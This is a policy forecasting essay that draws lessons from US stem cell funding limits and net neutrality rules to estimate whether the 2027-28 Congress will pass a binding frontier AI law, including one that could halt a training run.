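Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, so scientists hope to use them to study disease and replace damaged tissue. The cells come from embryos four to six days old, according to CNN's *Stem Cells Fast Facts* (2026), and removing them destroys the embryo. Every year since the mid-1990s, Congress has attached the Dickey-Wicker amendment to the funding bill for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. The amendment forbids federal funding of research that destroys an embryo, so James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin used money from Geron, a biotechnology company, when he first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998.

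Bill Clinton's lawyers argued that the amendment did not cover research on cells that others had already extracted with private money. NIH issued guidelines on that basis in August 2000, but it had not funded any such research when Clinton left office, according to *International Stem Cell Collaboration*. Bush froze the grant applications and announced his own policy on August 9, 2001. Federal money could pay for research on cell lines that already existed, but not on later ones. Bush said there were more than 60 existing lines, but only 21 proved usable.

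Congress twice passed bills to lift the limit, and Bush vetoed both. A Republican Congress passed the first in 2006, and the House fell 51 votes short of overriding the veto. Democrats won control of Congress that November, and the new Congress passed the second bill in 2007, but the limit stayed in place while Bush was president.

Barack Obama lifted the limit by executive order on March 9, 2009. NIH then had to write new guidelines, which it issued in July, and it approved the first new cell lines on December 2. Scientists therefore waited almost nine months before they could use federal money for research on a new line. The Dickey-Wicker amendment still barred them from using federal money to create lines.

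Two scientists who worked with adult stem cells sued, arguing that the policy increased competition for their grants. In *Sherley v. Sebelius*, a federal judge ruled on August 23, 2010, that the amendment probably barred the funding, and he ordered NIH to stop. An appeals court suspended his order 17 days later and overturned it in April 2011 by two votes to one. The majority deferred to NIH's reading of the amendment under *Chevron*. The Supreme Court has since overruled *Chevron*, so a similar policy would be harder to defend today, although older rulings that relied on it still stand. The lawsuit ended in January 2013, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

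Donald Trump left Obama's order in place throughout his first term, even though it had looked like a prime candidate for revocation because Obama signed it within his first 100 days and many Republicans opposed it. In Trump's second term, on January 23, NIH (2026) stopped reviewing new cell lines while it studied whether other methods could replace embryonic cells. NIH still cited Obama's order as the source of its authority, and scientists could keep using the 503 lines already approved. The pause probably had little effect at first, since NIH had not added a line since December 2023. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) replied that continued federal investment in embryonic cells remained essential.

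Policy on fetal tissue from abortions has swung more sharply. Trump restricted its use in federally funded research in June 2019, Joe Biden lifted the restrictions in April 2021, and NIH banned funding for it outright in January 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH imposes full ban of aborted fetal tissue in research*. In 2024, NIH supported 77 projects that used the tissue.

### How much research the 2001 limit cost

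In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) took 16 articles that NIH had listed in June 2001 as the core of human embryonic stem cell research and counted how often later articles cited them each year until 2007. They used citations to measure follow-on research, since a scientist building on Thomson's work would normally cite his article or a similar one.

Other countries were gaining ground across all of science, so a drop in American citations alone would be weak evidence that the policy had an effect. The study therefore made the same count for RNA interference, a method of switching off genes that American scientists also pioneered in 1998 and that no president restricted. It measured the policy's effect as how much more American citations fell, relative to foreign ones, in stem cell research than in RNA interference. This design, called difference-in-differences, assumes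 that the two fields would otherwise have spread around the world in the same way.

American stem cell research output was 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, the last year in the data, the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The shortfall averaged 41% from 2002 to 2007, equivalent to about two and a half years of expected output if each year is counted equally.

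The study also estimates a 51% shortfall for 2001. The August policy cannot explain it, since research in this field takes roughly six months to a year to reach print. Furman and colleagues point to the disputed 2000 election and the uncertainty that followed. This may be partly right, but the field was tiny then, so chance could have moved the early figures substantially.

The comparison with foreign scientists may also exaggerate the American loss. If laboratories abroad expanded because the Americans had pulled back, the gap reflects foreign gains as well as American losses. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) report in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* that interviewees in China, India and Brazil told the researcher Dominique McMahon that American reluctance had given them an opening.

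Vakili and colleagues were more optimistic about the United States, concluding that the policy had no significant effect on total American output. They counted 1,847 articles on human embryonic stem cells, and American scientists contributed to 34% of those published from 1999 to 2010. Over the same years, the American share was also 34% in RNA interference and 29% in other stem cell research. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* also found no decline in the relative American contribution.

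Both teams describe an early lag and a later recovery. They reach different conclusions mainly because Vakili and colleagues use a single total for 1999 to 2010. Only 42 of the articles they count appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so a collapse in those years hardly affects the total. The year-by-year estimates are more useful to a forecaster because a rule on AI could matter most in the few years before a milestone.

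Another comparison in the same data bears more directly on AI. Vakili and colleagues sorted other countries into those with flexible policies and ten with constrained ones, which typically made research on human embryonic stem cells illegal. The constrained countries produced 11% of the world's articles on human embryonic stem cells, less than half their share of articles on RNA interference (25%) or other stem cells (28%). This is a correlation, and public attitudes may have discouraged some research that the law allowed. But it suggests that prohibition reduced research much more than withholding federal money did.

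### Who replaced the federal money

Bush's policy did not restrict private or state funding, but using that money was expensive. A laboratory with federal grants had to keep its work on newer cell lines physically and organizationally separate, with its own equipment. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, said he was limiting his effort in the field because the arrangements took time and resources from other work.

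Rich universities could manage this more easily. Furman and colleagues estimate that output fell by about 33% at the top 25 American universities and 46% at other American institutions. Only the top group recovered almost completely after 2003. Harvard's stem cell institute, founded in 2004, had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Articles Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001, so working with a partner in a country with looser rules was another way around the limit.

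State governments spent more than NIH, but they started later. California's voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research in November 2004, though lawsuits delayed the main bond sales until 2007. New Jersey became the first state to fund research projects in December 2005. By 2007, the states provided $250 million a year, according to Vakili and colleagues, while NIH spent $88 million on human embryonic stem cells in fiscal year 2008. Output in states that funded the research early grew quickly after about 2007, while output in states that never funded it declined.

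The recovery began in 2004, so state money cannot have started it. Private donors and foreign partners better explain the first years, and state funding better explains the later ones. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argued that the federal limit had increased total funding by mobilizing states, companies and charities. The limit probably prompted some of that money, but nobody knows how much would have arrived anyway.

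None of these substitutes fully replaced federal support for creating new cell lines, the work Bush's policy targeted. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy*, found that American performance in this work fell relative to other research on embryonic stem cells, while countries with flexible policies increased their effort. Creating new lines accounted for less than 10% of articles in the field, so the loss hardly shows in the totals.

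### What uncertainty did on its own

The 2010 injunction was in force for only 17 days, so it is a rare chance to study the effects of uncertainty separately from those of the restriction itself. Levine (2011), in *Policy uncertainty and the conduct of stem cell research*, surveyed 370 American stem cell scientists that November, two months after the appeals court suspended the order. Fifty (14%) said they were delaying embryonic stem cell research, 34 (9%) were shifting away from it, and 44 (12%) said uncertainty was impeding their work, according to California Healthline's *Survey*. Scientists who did not use embryonic cells also reported harm.

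These figures record what scientists said soon after a shock, and those it upset may have been more likely to respond. The survey did not measure how many carried out their plans to leave the field, but it shows that a court order can disrupt research even after it stops applying, while scientists wait for the final ruling. Aaron Levine, the study's author, told scientists to expect further fluctuations and asked Congress to settle the matter by law, though he thought that unlikely, according to Georgia Tech's *Levine on Conduct of Stem Cell Research* (2011).

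### Net neutrality under one unchanged statute

Net neutrality is a closer legal parallel to AI, because the government was regulating private companies instead of deciding what to fund. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can regulate a "telecommunications service" much as it regulates telephone companies, but it has far less power over an "information service." Congress defined both terms in 1996 but never said which one covers broadband. In 2005 the Supreme Court deferred under *Chevron* to the FCC's decision to classify cable broadband as an information service, which left a later commission free to choose the other reading.

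The FCC's first attempts to regulate broadband providers failed because it had not classified broadband as a telecommunications service. In 2008 it ordered Comcast to stop interfering with customers who used the file-sharing system BitTorrent. An appeals court threw out the order in April 2010, ruling that the commission had not identified any statute that authorized it. That December the FCC adopted general rules that banned blocking and discrimination and required disclosure. In January 2014 the same court struck down the bans because they imposed telephone-style duties on companies whose service the FCC still classified as an information service, but it left the disclosure requirement in place.

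In February 2015, Obama's FCC voted three to two to reclassify broadband as a telecommunications service and restore the bans. The court upheld this decision in 2016. Trump's FCC reversed the classification in December 2017, also by three votes to two. In May 2018, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to cancel the repeal under the Congressional Review Act, but the House never voted on it. The court upheld most of the 2017 decision in 2019.

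Biden promised to bring the rules back, but the Senate did not confirm a third Democratic commissioner until September 2023. The FCC restored the rules in April 2024, more than three years after Biden's inauguration. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit suspended them before they took effect and struck them down on January 2, 2025. Because of *Loper Bright*, the judges did not defer to the FCC, and concluded that broadband is an information service. Supporters of the rules did not ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling by the deadline that August.

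| Federal bans on blocking and discrimination | In force | What ended them |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted December 2010 | November 2011 to January 2014 (26 months) | An appeals court |
| Adopted February 2015 | June 2015 to June 2018 (36 months) | A new administration's repeal |
| Adopted April 2024 | Never | An appeals court |

The bans were in force for 62 of the 168 months between December 2010 and January 2025, or 37%. Democrats, who supported them, held the presidency for about 71% of that period. The gap came from slow rulemaking, a vacant seat and court defeats. A modeler who assumed that the bans applied whenever a Democrat was president would have estimated almost twice their actual time in force.

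Repeal was also slow. The 2015 rules stayed in force for almost 17 months after Trump took office, even though his party had a majority on the commission from the start. The Sixth Circuit's ruling makes another reversal less likely, because a future FCC would need a new statute or a different ruling from the Supreme Court to restore the rules.

### Whether broadband investment moved

Economists disagree about whether the rules reduced investment. In 2017, George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a think tank critical of the rules, compared the telecommunications industry with others that had followed a similar path before 2010. He estimated that the threat of reclassification had cut telecommunications investment by $30 billion to $40 billion a year from 2011 to 2015. Hal Singer, an economist who also opposed the 2015 rules, found that capital spending by 12 large providers fell by 5.6% between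 2014 and 2016. The advocacy group Free Press, which supported the rules, found that publicly traded providers invested 5% more in the two years after the 2015 vote than in the two years before.

Singer and Free Press examined many of the same companies. Singer removed spending he considered unrelated to American broadband, such as AT&T's spending in Mexico and on the satellite television business it bought in 2015, while Free Press used the companies' reported totals. Neither calculation shows what companies would have spent without the rules. Mobile companies had also just finished much of their 4G construction, which would have lowered spending anyway.

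Ford does try to estimate what would have happened otherwise, but his result depends on which industries he chose for comparison. It also implies that investment should have risen strongly once the threat was gone. According to the trade association USTelecom, broadband providers' capital spending rose to about $80 billion in 2018, the year the repeal took effect, and fell to about $78 billion in 2019. Ford's data cover a broader industry, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a recovery on the scale he implies should still have been visible.

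Two academic studies also disagree. Christopher Hooton, who had worked for a trade group of internet companies that favored the rules, found no effect of the American rule changes on investment. Wolfgang Briglauer and colleagues compared countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and found that net neutrality rules substantially reduced investment in fiber networks. Their comparison has more variation because countries adopted rules at different times, but those countries may also have differed in other policies that affect fiber. Overall, the evidence fits a small effect in the United States better than a large one, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

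Broadband companies gave conflicting accounts of how the prospect of new rules affected their investment. In November 2014, AT&T's chief executive said the company would pause plans to bring fiber to 100 cities until it knew the rules. A month later, Verizon's chief financial officer told investors that the prospect of reclassification did not influence how his company invested. AT&T was lobbying against the rules at the time, so its threat is weak evidence. Verizon's statement is stronger evidence because it went against the industry's argument.

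Broadband providers were more cautious about the practices in dispute. Selling websites faster delivery did not become a significant business after the 2018 repeal of net neutrality rules. Possible explanations are public hostility, weak demand, state laws and the chance that the rules would return.

### State rules that outlasted the federal ones

When the FCC repealed its rules in 2017, it also barred states from writing their own. The appeals court struck down that ban in 2019. The commission had argued that it lacked authority to impose such rules on broadband, and the court held that an agency generally cannot stop states from regulating something it has no power to regulate itself.

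Washington State and California passed net neutrality laws in 2018. California's took effect in March 2021, after a judge refused to block it, and an appeals court upheld it in 2022, so Californians had net neutrality protection while there were no federal rules. The law also affected some customers in other states. AT&T responded to it by ending a program nationwide that let companies pay to keep their content from counting against customers' data limits, explaining that it could not run the program elsewhere while complying with California's law.

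### What carries over to AI training

| | Stem cells | Broadband | A federal limit on AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the policy controlled | Federal grants | How private companies treated traffic | Whether private companies may train a model |
| Main ways around it | Donors, states, foreign partners | Little need for any | Smaller runs, better algorithms, training abroad |
| Who could reverse it | The president | The FCC or a court | Depends on the instrument |
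| Measured effect | Output 59% below expectation at first, near normal after six years | Disputed, probably small | Unknown |

A funding limit like Bush's would barely affect frontier AI, because private companies pay for the training. Private money was the most helpful way around that limit for stem cell scientists, but it would not exempt AI developers from a prohibition. The ten countries that restricted stem cell research itself are therefore a better guide to a stringent frontier rule than the United States is, although their low output reflects many years of restriction.

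We can't assume frontier AI developers would recover as the top universities did, either. Those universities had the money to work around a limit that applied to everybody, but a frontier rule would target the richest developers and could exempt everyone else. Regulators would also have only a handful of companies to watch, so evading the rule would be harder than it would be among hundreds of university laboratories.

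Foreign work could replace American work in both fields, but AI companies would find this harder to arrange. A stem cell scientist could collaborate with a colleague in Israel or Britain at modest cost. An AI company would have to find a very large data center abroad, and Washington could use export controls to keep it from taking chips or model weights there. Work is more likely to shift to developers that are already foreign. If American scientists would otherwise have produced a third of the world's stem cell articles, a 41% shortfall in their output would have cut the world total by about 14%, and by less if foreign laboratories did some of the missing work. Forecasters should likewise expect a limit on American companies to delay a worldwide AI milestone less than an American one.

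Technical substitutes may matter more. In 2006 and 2007, scientists learned to turn adult cells into cells that behave much like embryonic stem cells, which made the federal limit less important. NIH spending on the newer cells is rising, while its spending on embryonic cells has not grown since 2019. Developers facing a cap on training compute would likewise have a reason to improve algorithms or get more out of models they had already trained. The effect of a cap could therefore fade while the rule remained fully in force, as the effect of the federal limit on stem cell research did from 2004.

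During that adjustment, American output was lowest in 2003, two years after the policy began, and did not approach normal until 2007. If a cap on training took effect in January 2030 and the milestone would otherwise have arrived around the end of 2031, the two years in between would be the ones when developers had adapted least. AI companies might adapt faster than universities, but a modeler should not use the small long-run effect on stem cell research as an estimate of a cap's effect over two years.

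The broadband investment studies are of little use for predicting the effects of a training limit. Net neutrality rules restricted some ways of earning money from a network but never stopped a company from building one, and customers kept paying for access. A training limit would restrict the production of the new model itself. The legal history does apply to a training limit. An agency relying on an old statute needed years to impose net neutrality rules and lost most of them in court.

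State law could also outlast a federal reversal. If an agency repealed an AI training rule on the grounds that it never had authority to issue the rule, the agency would probably also lack the power to override state limits, so supporters of preemption would need Congress to act. But a state would have less power over training than California has over broadband. A broadband provider needs a network in California to serve Californians, while a developer can train a model in Texas and sell it in California. To limit training, a state would have to attach conditions to doing business there, and companies could challenge those conditions as an attempt to regulate conduct elsewhere.

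## Will the Congress of 2027 and 2028 pass a binding frontier AI law?

Congress will probably send Donald Trump a bill on frontier AI before the end of 2028, and there is roughly a 30% to 50% chance that one becomes law. The chance that such a law delays, caps or forbids a training run by then is about 2% to 8%. Democrats can pass a strict bill in the House without Republican votes and need four Republicans to pass it in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and 30 in the House, and most bills that could attract that many would not restrict training.

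### The votes

Democrats have won 260 of the 435 House seats, the largest majority either party has won since 1990 (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). Two Louisiana districts hold runoffs on December 12, and Republicans are the favorites in both, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. If they win both, the House will be split 260 to 175. The Senate will have 56 Democrats, counting independents who side with them, and 44 Republicans.

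| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 of 175 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |

A veto would be harder to override in the Senate, where Democrats would need a quarter of the Republicans, than in the House, where they would need about a sixth. These figures assume that everyone votes and no Democrat defects.

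The political scientist Keith Krehbiel explains in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) why the president's position matters so much. With senators ranked from most to least eager for a law, its passage depends on the 60th senator if the president will sign it and on the 67th if he will veto it. Trump's view of a bill therefore decides whether Democrats have to satisfy their fourth most sympathetic Republican senator or their eleventh.

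Democrats could abolish the filibuster by simple majority, but that would gain them little. The president could still veto a bill too partisan to attract four Republican senators, and Democrats would need 11 to override the veto.

The party opposing the president last controlled both chambers in 2015 and 2016, under Barack Obama, and before that in 2007 and 2008, under George W. Bush. The two presidents vetoed 21 bills in those years, and Congress overrode five. Today's Democrats start closer to the two thirds needed to override a veto than either of those majorities did. In 2007, Democrats needed 57 House Republicans and 16 Republican senators to reach that threshold.

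But the five successful overrides are poor precedents for a limit on AI. They concerned water projects, farm programs (twice), Medicare payments to doctors, and the right of September 11 families to sue Saudi Arabia. Each bill gave something to a group that members of both parties wanted to help. A limit on AI training would have no such group behind it. Bush's second stem cell veto, which Congress did not override, is a closer match.

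### What divided government does to lawmaking

Divided government does not stop Congress from passing important laws. *Divided We Govern* (David Mayhew, 1991) counted an average of 12.8 important laws per two-year Congress when one party held the presidency and both chambers, and 11.7 when control was split. *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress* (Howell, Adler and colleagues, 2000) sorted laws from 1945 to 1994 by importance and found that divided government cut the number of landmark laws by about 30% but made no real difference to laws one step below that. A law requiring AI developers to report incidents would probably belong in the lower group, while a licensing system for training runs would be a landmark.

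Both studies count the laws that passed without measuring how much Congress had tried to pass. Sarah Binder addressed this in *The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock* (1999) by using New York Times editorials to list the issues each Congress faced and counting how many ended without a law. By her measure, divided government did increase gridlock, and so did disagreement between the House and the Senate. She later found in *Polarized We Govern?* (2014) that, at times, about three quarters of the most prominent issues ended in deadlock.

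AI will be a prominent issue in 2027. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau and colleagues. Even the worst Congress in Binder's data passed laws on about one in four prominent issues, so 25% is a reasonable starting point for the chance of some frontier AI law. It is only a starting point for the chance of a binding one, because Binder can count an issue as settled by a law that restrains nobody.

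### What has happened to AI bills since 2023

Congress has debated frontier AI for nearly four years without passing a law on it. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body to license advanced models. That autumn, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of closed forums with AI executives and their critics, and he published a bipartisan roadmap the following May. In late 2024, a Senate bill, S. 5616, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing. The bill expired within weeks, when that Congress ended.

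The main AI law that did pass dealt with a harm voters could easily picture. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The House passed it 409 to 2. Opponents of regulation also lost badly in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

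Wide support does not guarantee a law. The Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, and the House never voted on it.

The latest round of federal AI legislation began in June 2026 with a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required audits of the leading laboratories twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, followed in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.

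Two Congresses without a frontier statute are too short a record for a proper base rate. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which turns zero out of two into one out of four. That is again 25%, but two crude methods can easily agree by accident.

### What the pending bills would do to a training run

The FRONTIER Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill's text (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) counts later fine-tuning toward that total, so a company could not stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Most of the duties would not slow training much. Developers would have to report safety incidents, assess their models regularly and submit to audits by private organizations that the government licenses.

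Section 8 is different because it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The secretary would first have to find in writing that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. Such an order would be a stringent frontier rule, but the power to issue it would not be, because companies would have nothing to obey until the secretary issued one, and the secretary will work for Trump until January 2029.

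The rest of the act would start slowly. The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the new office's tasks, which include licensing auditors, writing rules for their reports and deciding what counts as a substantial modification of a model. If Congress passed the bill in April 2027 and the office kept to a fast 22-month schedule, the office's main rules would take effect in February 2029, under the next president.

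The bill has not left committee since its introduction on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan is now rewriting it. The original would stop states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Her November 19 outline would keep more protective state laws and displace only weaker ones. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

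Two other bipartisan bills would regulate models that companies have already built. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that disobeyed could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

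The Kill Switch Act would not cover a model in training, because the model has earned no money yet. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, and the July breach at Hugging Face, an AI platform, began during such testing. A shutdown order could still slow the next training run if it covered a model that the company's own researchers were using, as Anthropic's were in June.

The American AI Security Act, by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would make the voluntary review in Trump's June order mandatory. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to examine a model before its release, and could take 30 more. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a company could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. The review would not cover training.

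Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework but no bill. It calls for enforceable safety standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Those standards would restrain training only if they covered it. The framework's reporting duties would cover training more clearly. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), developers would have to report incidents that include loss of control over AI agents and "unsafe recursive self-improvement," in which AI systems design more capable ones.

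The bills that would directly stop training come mostly from the left of the party. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Crowell & Moring, it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply from 10^25 operations, with a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took twice that many operations, so the pause would cover even models no larger than the best of 2023.

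The bill also permanently bans superintelligence. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban could cover current models, because they already speed up AI research.

Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress itself and have it reapproved every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework does not define "AI company." A laboratory without a required charter could not legally operate, so it could not train models.

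| Proposal | Main sponsors | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D), Obernolte (R) | In House committees; no text yet for Trahan's rewrite | An emergency order could stop a run; otherwise reports and audits |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | In a House committee | None directly; could take away a model that researchers use |
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | In House committees | None; review of up to 60 days before release |
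| Cantwell framework | Cantwell (D) | No bill | Depends on the standards that NIST writes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | In committees of both chambers | Pauses work above 10^25 operations until a new agency exists |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Khanna (D) | Planned | Prohibits models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist |
| National AI Charter Act | Jayapal (D) | No bill | Forbids work without a charter |

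Apart from the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, the proposals with a Republican among their main sponsors concern finished models. This could change, as Crowell & Moring sees some bipartisan support emerging even for a ban on superintelligence, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposals to slow development. But passing a law over Trump's objection would take 11 such Republicans in the Senate.

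### The chip controls in the defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy, is the best current test of what Congress can pass. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so members often try to attach smaller bills to it. In early December, the last of the committee and party leaders whose consent was needed agreed to attach three bills on chip exports, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

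The AI OVERWATCH Act would block, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported advanced chips. The MATCH Act would tighten limits on the machines that make chips. Neither chamber had voted on the final package when Eastland wrote, and the White House could still press for changes.

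The same route failed a year earlier, when Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded negotiators to drop the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Yet the defense bill that the House passed later that year contained no comparable limits on chip exports.

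If the chip measures survive, Congress will have shown that it can legislate on AI inputs even while a rich company lobbies against it. Supporters of the TikTok law also attached it to a larger bill, a foreign aid package, in April 2024. A frontier AI measure could be attached to the defense bills due in December 2027 and December 2028. A president can veto a defense bill, as Trump did in December 2020, but that was the only one of his ten first-term vetoes that Congress overrode.

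Passing chip controls would be only limited evidence that Congress can pass a cap on training. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the three bills mostly write into law something he already claims to want. But he opposes limits on American developers for fear that they might help China. To pass a cap on training, Congress would need Trump, or 11 Republican senators, to accept a measure they think might help China.

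The fate of the chip measures will be more informative about a frontier AI law if they fail than if they pass. If negotiators drop them again, after a scandal and with leaders of both parties in favor, forecasters should lower their estimate of the chance that a frontier law passes, because it has less support and a more determined opponent in the White House.

### Why observers disagree

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written the morning after the election, Hashim (2026) expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027, with tough safety standards, mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, and narrower limits on state laws. He argues that Democrats need only four Republican senators, who are free to defy Trump after their party's defeat, and that members of Congress fear the AI industry's political spending less because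 it achieved so little. He also thinks that Trump may turn on the advisers who led the party to defeat, and that companies will soften their opposition because they expect a Democratic president after 2028.

Lawyers who advise AI companies expect much less. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) concludes that Congress can investigate, fund, delay and decline, but is unlikely to enact a different AI policy without Trump's signature. The analysis in the National Law Review warns of possible gridlock until the 2028 campaign and rates chip export controls and children's online safety as the most likely areas for legislation. But it says a poor Republican result could make the administration reconsider, since 66% of registered voters in an October survey wanted more AI regulation.

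Hashim is right about the four senators. His case that Trump will sign is weaker, because it rests on a guess about how Trump reacts to losing. Trump's record on AI is mixed but mostly suggests he would not. He kept the June review voluntary and has encouraged companies to police themselves, although the head of his Super Intelligence Force has discussed mandatory incident reports.

Trump can also refuse to sign a bill he has no objection to. The New Republic's *The TNR Blue Book* describes how he refused to sign a housing bill, which both chambers had passed easily, until Congress also passed his voting bill, the SAVE America Act. Under the Constitution, an unsigned bill becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays, if Congress is still in session. Trump could therefore let a popular AI bill become law without endorsing it. But if Congress sent him the bill in its last days and adjourned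 before the ten days were up, the bill would fail without his signature.

Democrats also have to agree with each other, and they mainly disagree about state laws. The White House asked Congress in March to override those laws, so doing that would be the obvious thing to offer Trump in exchange for safety duties. Many Democrats now refuse that trade. Lieu, just elected to House Democrats' fourth-highest post, would reject a bill that prevents states from going further. The New Republic's *This Could Be the Biggest Issue of 2027* quotes critics who think even the softened FRONTIER Act does more harm than good because it blocks stronger state rules on incident reports and audits.

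A large Democratic majority could make this harder to resolve. If Democrats needed dozens of Republican votes, they would have to make concessions. With 260 House seats, they could pass the bill they prefer without Obernolte and campaign on it if Trump vetoed it, which would be a reasonable political strategy but would not produce a law.

Congress will also have limited time to pass a law. CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* describes an agenda for the first 100 days focused on health care, the cost of living, and investigations of the administration. Democrats also have not settled who will write the AI bills. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee and Senator Chris Van Hollen wants a joint panel of both chambers, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against any new panel that might take work from their committees. Newsroom America's *Democrats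 Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes journalist Casey Newton's warning that Congress spent years after 2016 promising to regulate social media but never meaningfully did so.

The social media comparison probably makes the outlook seem too bleak. Some AI companies have asked for federal rules, and an advocate of mandatory audits told AP that the next Congress has "real dealmaking potential." The comparison casts more doubt on Hashim's schedule than on his direction. To pass a law by June 2027 that makes approval mandatory for the most powerful models, Democrats would have to settle their dispute over state laws, write a bill and win Trump's consent within six months. The chance of that is probably below one in ten.

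### The odds of a statute by the end of 2028

Forecasters need to define a binding frontier AI law before they estimate the probability that one will pass. A workable definition is a federal law, enacted between January 3, 2027, and December 31, 2028, that imposes at least one safety duty on developers based on a model's training compute, cost or capabilities. A duty to report incidents would count, but chip export controls, a study or a voluntary program would not.

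1. The chance that Congress sends the president such a measure, alone or inside a larger bill, is about 60% to 75%. Democrats control both chambers, and the bipartisan bills already exist. The Kids Online Safety Act shows how a popular bill can still fail between the chambers.
2. If Congress sends him one, the chance that it becomes law is about 50% to 70%. Democrats might send a bill they expect him to veto, which pulls the number down. A modest reporting duty inside a defense bill, which he would be reluctant to veto, pulls it up.
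3. Multiplying the low figures gives 30%, and multiplying the high ones gives 53%, or roughly 30% to 50%.

This estimate is above the 25% based on the historical record, mainly because AI is more prominent than it was in 2023 or 2025 and the majorities are larger. The range includes the chance that a serious AI incident pushes Congress to act. It should be wide because both inputs are judgments, and a forecaster who thought Trump would veto any bill with a binding duty could reasonably put the probability below 20%.

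A stringent law is less likely. Perhaps a third to a half of the possible laws would include an emergency power to halt training or internal use, like the one in Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. That makes the chance of a law with such a power 10% to 25%. If it passed, the chance that Trump's commerce secretary would use the power against a training run or a model in internal use before the end of 2028 might be 10% to 20%. The chance that the law passes and the secretary uses the power by then is therefore 1% to 5%.

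Congress could also pass a law that itself capped training or required a permit for it, and that took effect by then. This would need either Trump's signature on a kind of rule he has made a point of disclaiming, or the votes of a quarter of Senate Republicans to override his veto. A chance of 1% to 3% seems high enough. Adding the chances of the two routes gives 2% to 8%, nearly all of it in 2028, because even a bill that passed early would need time to take effect.

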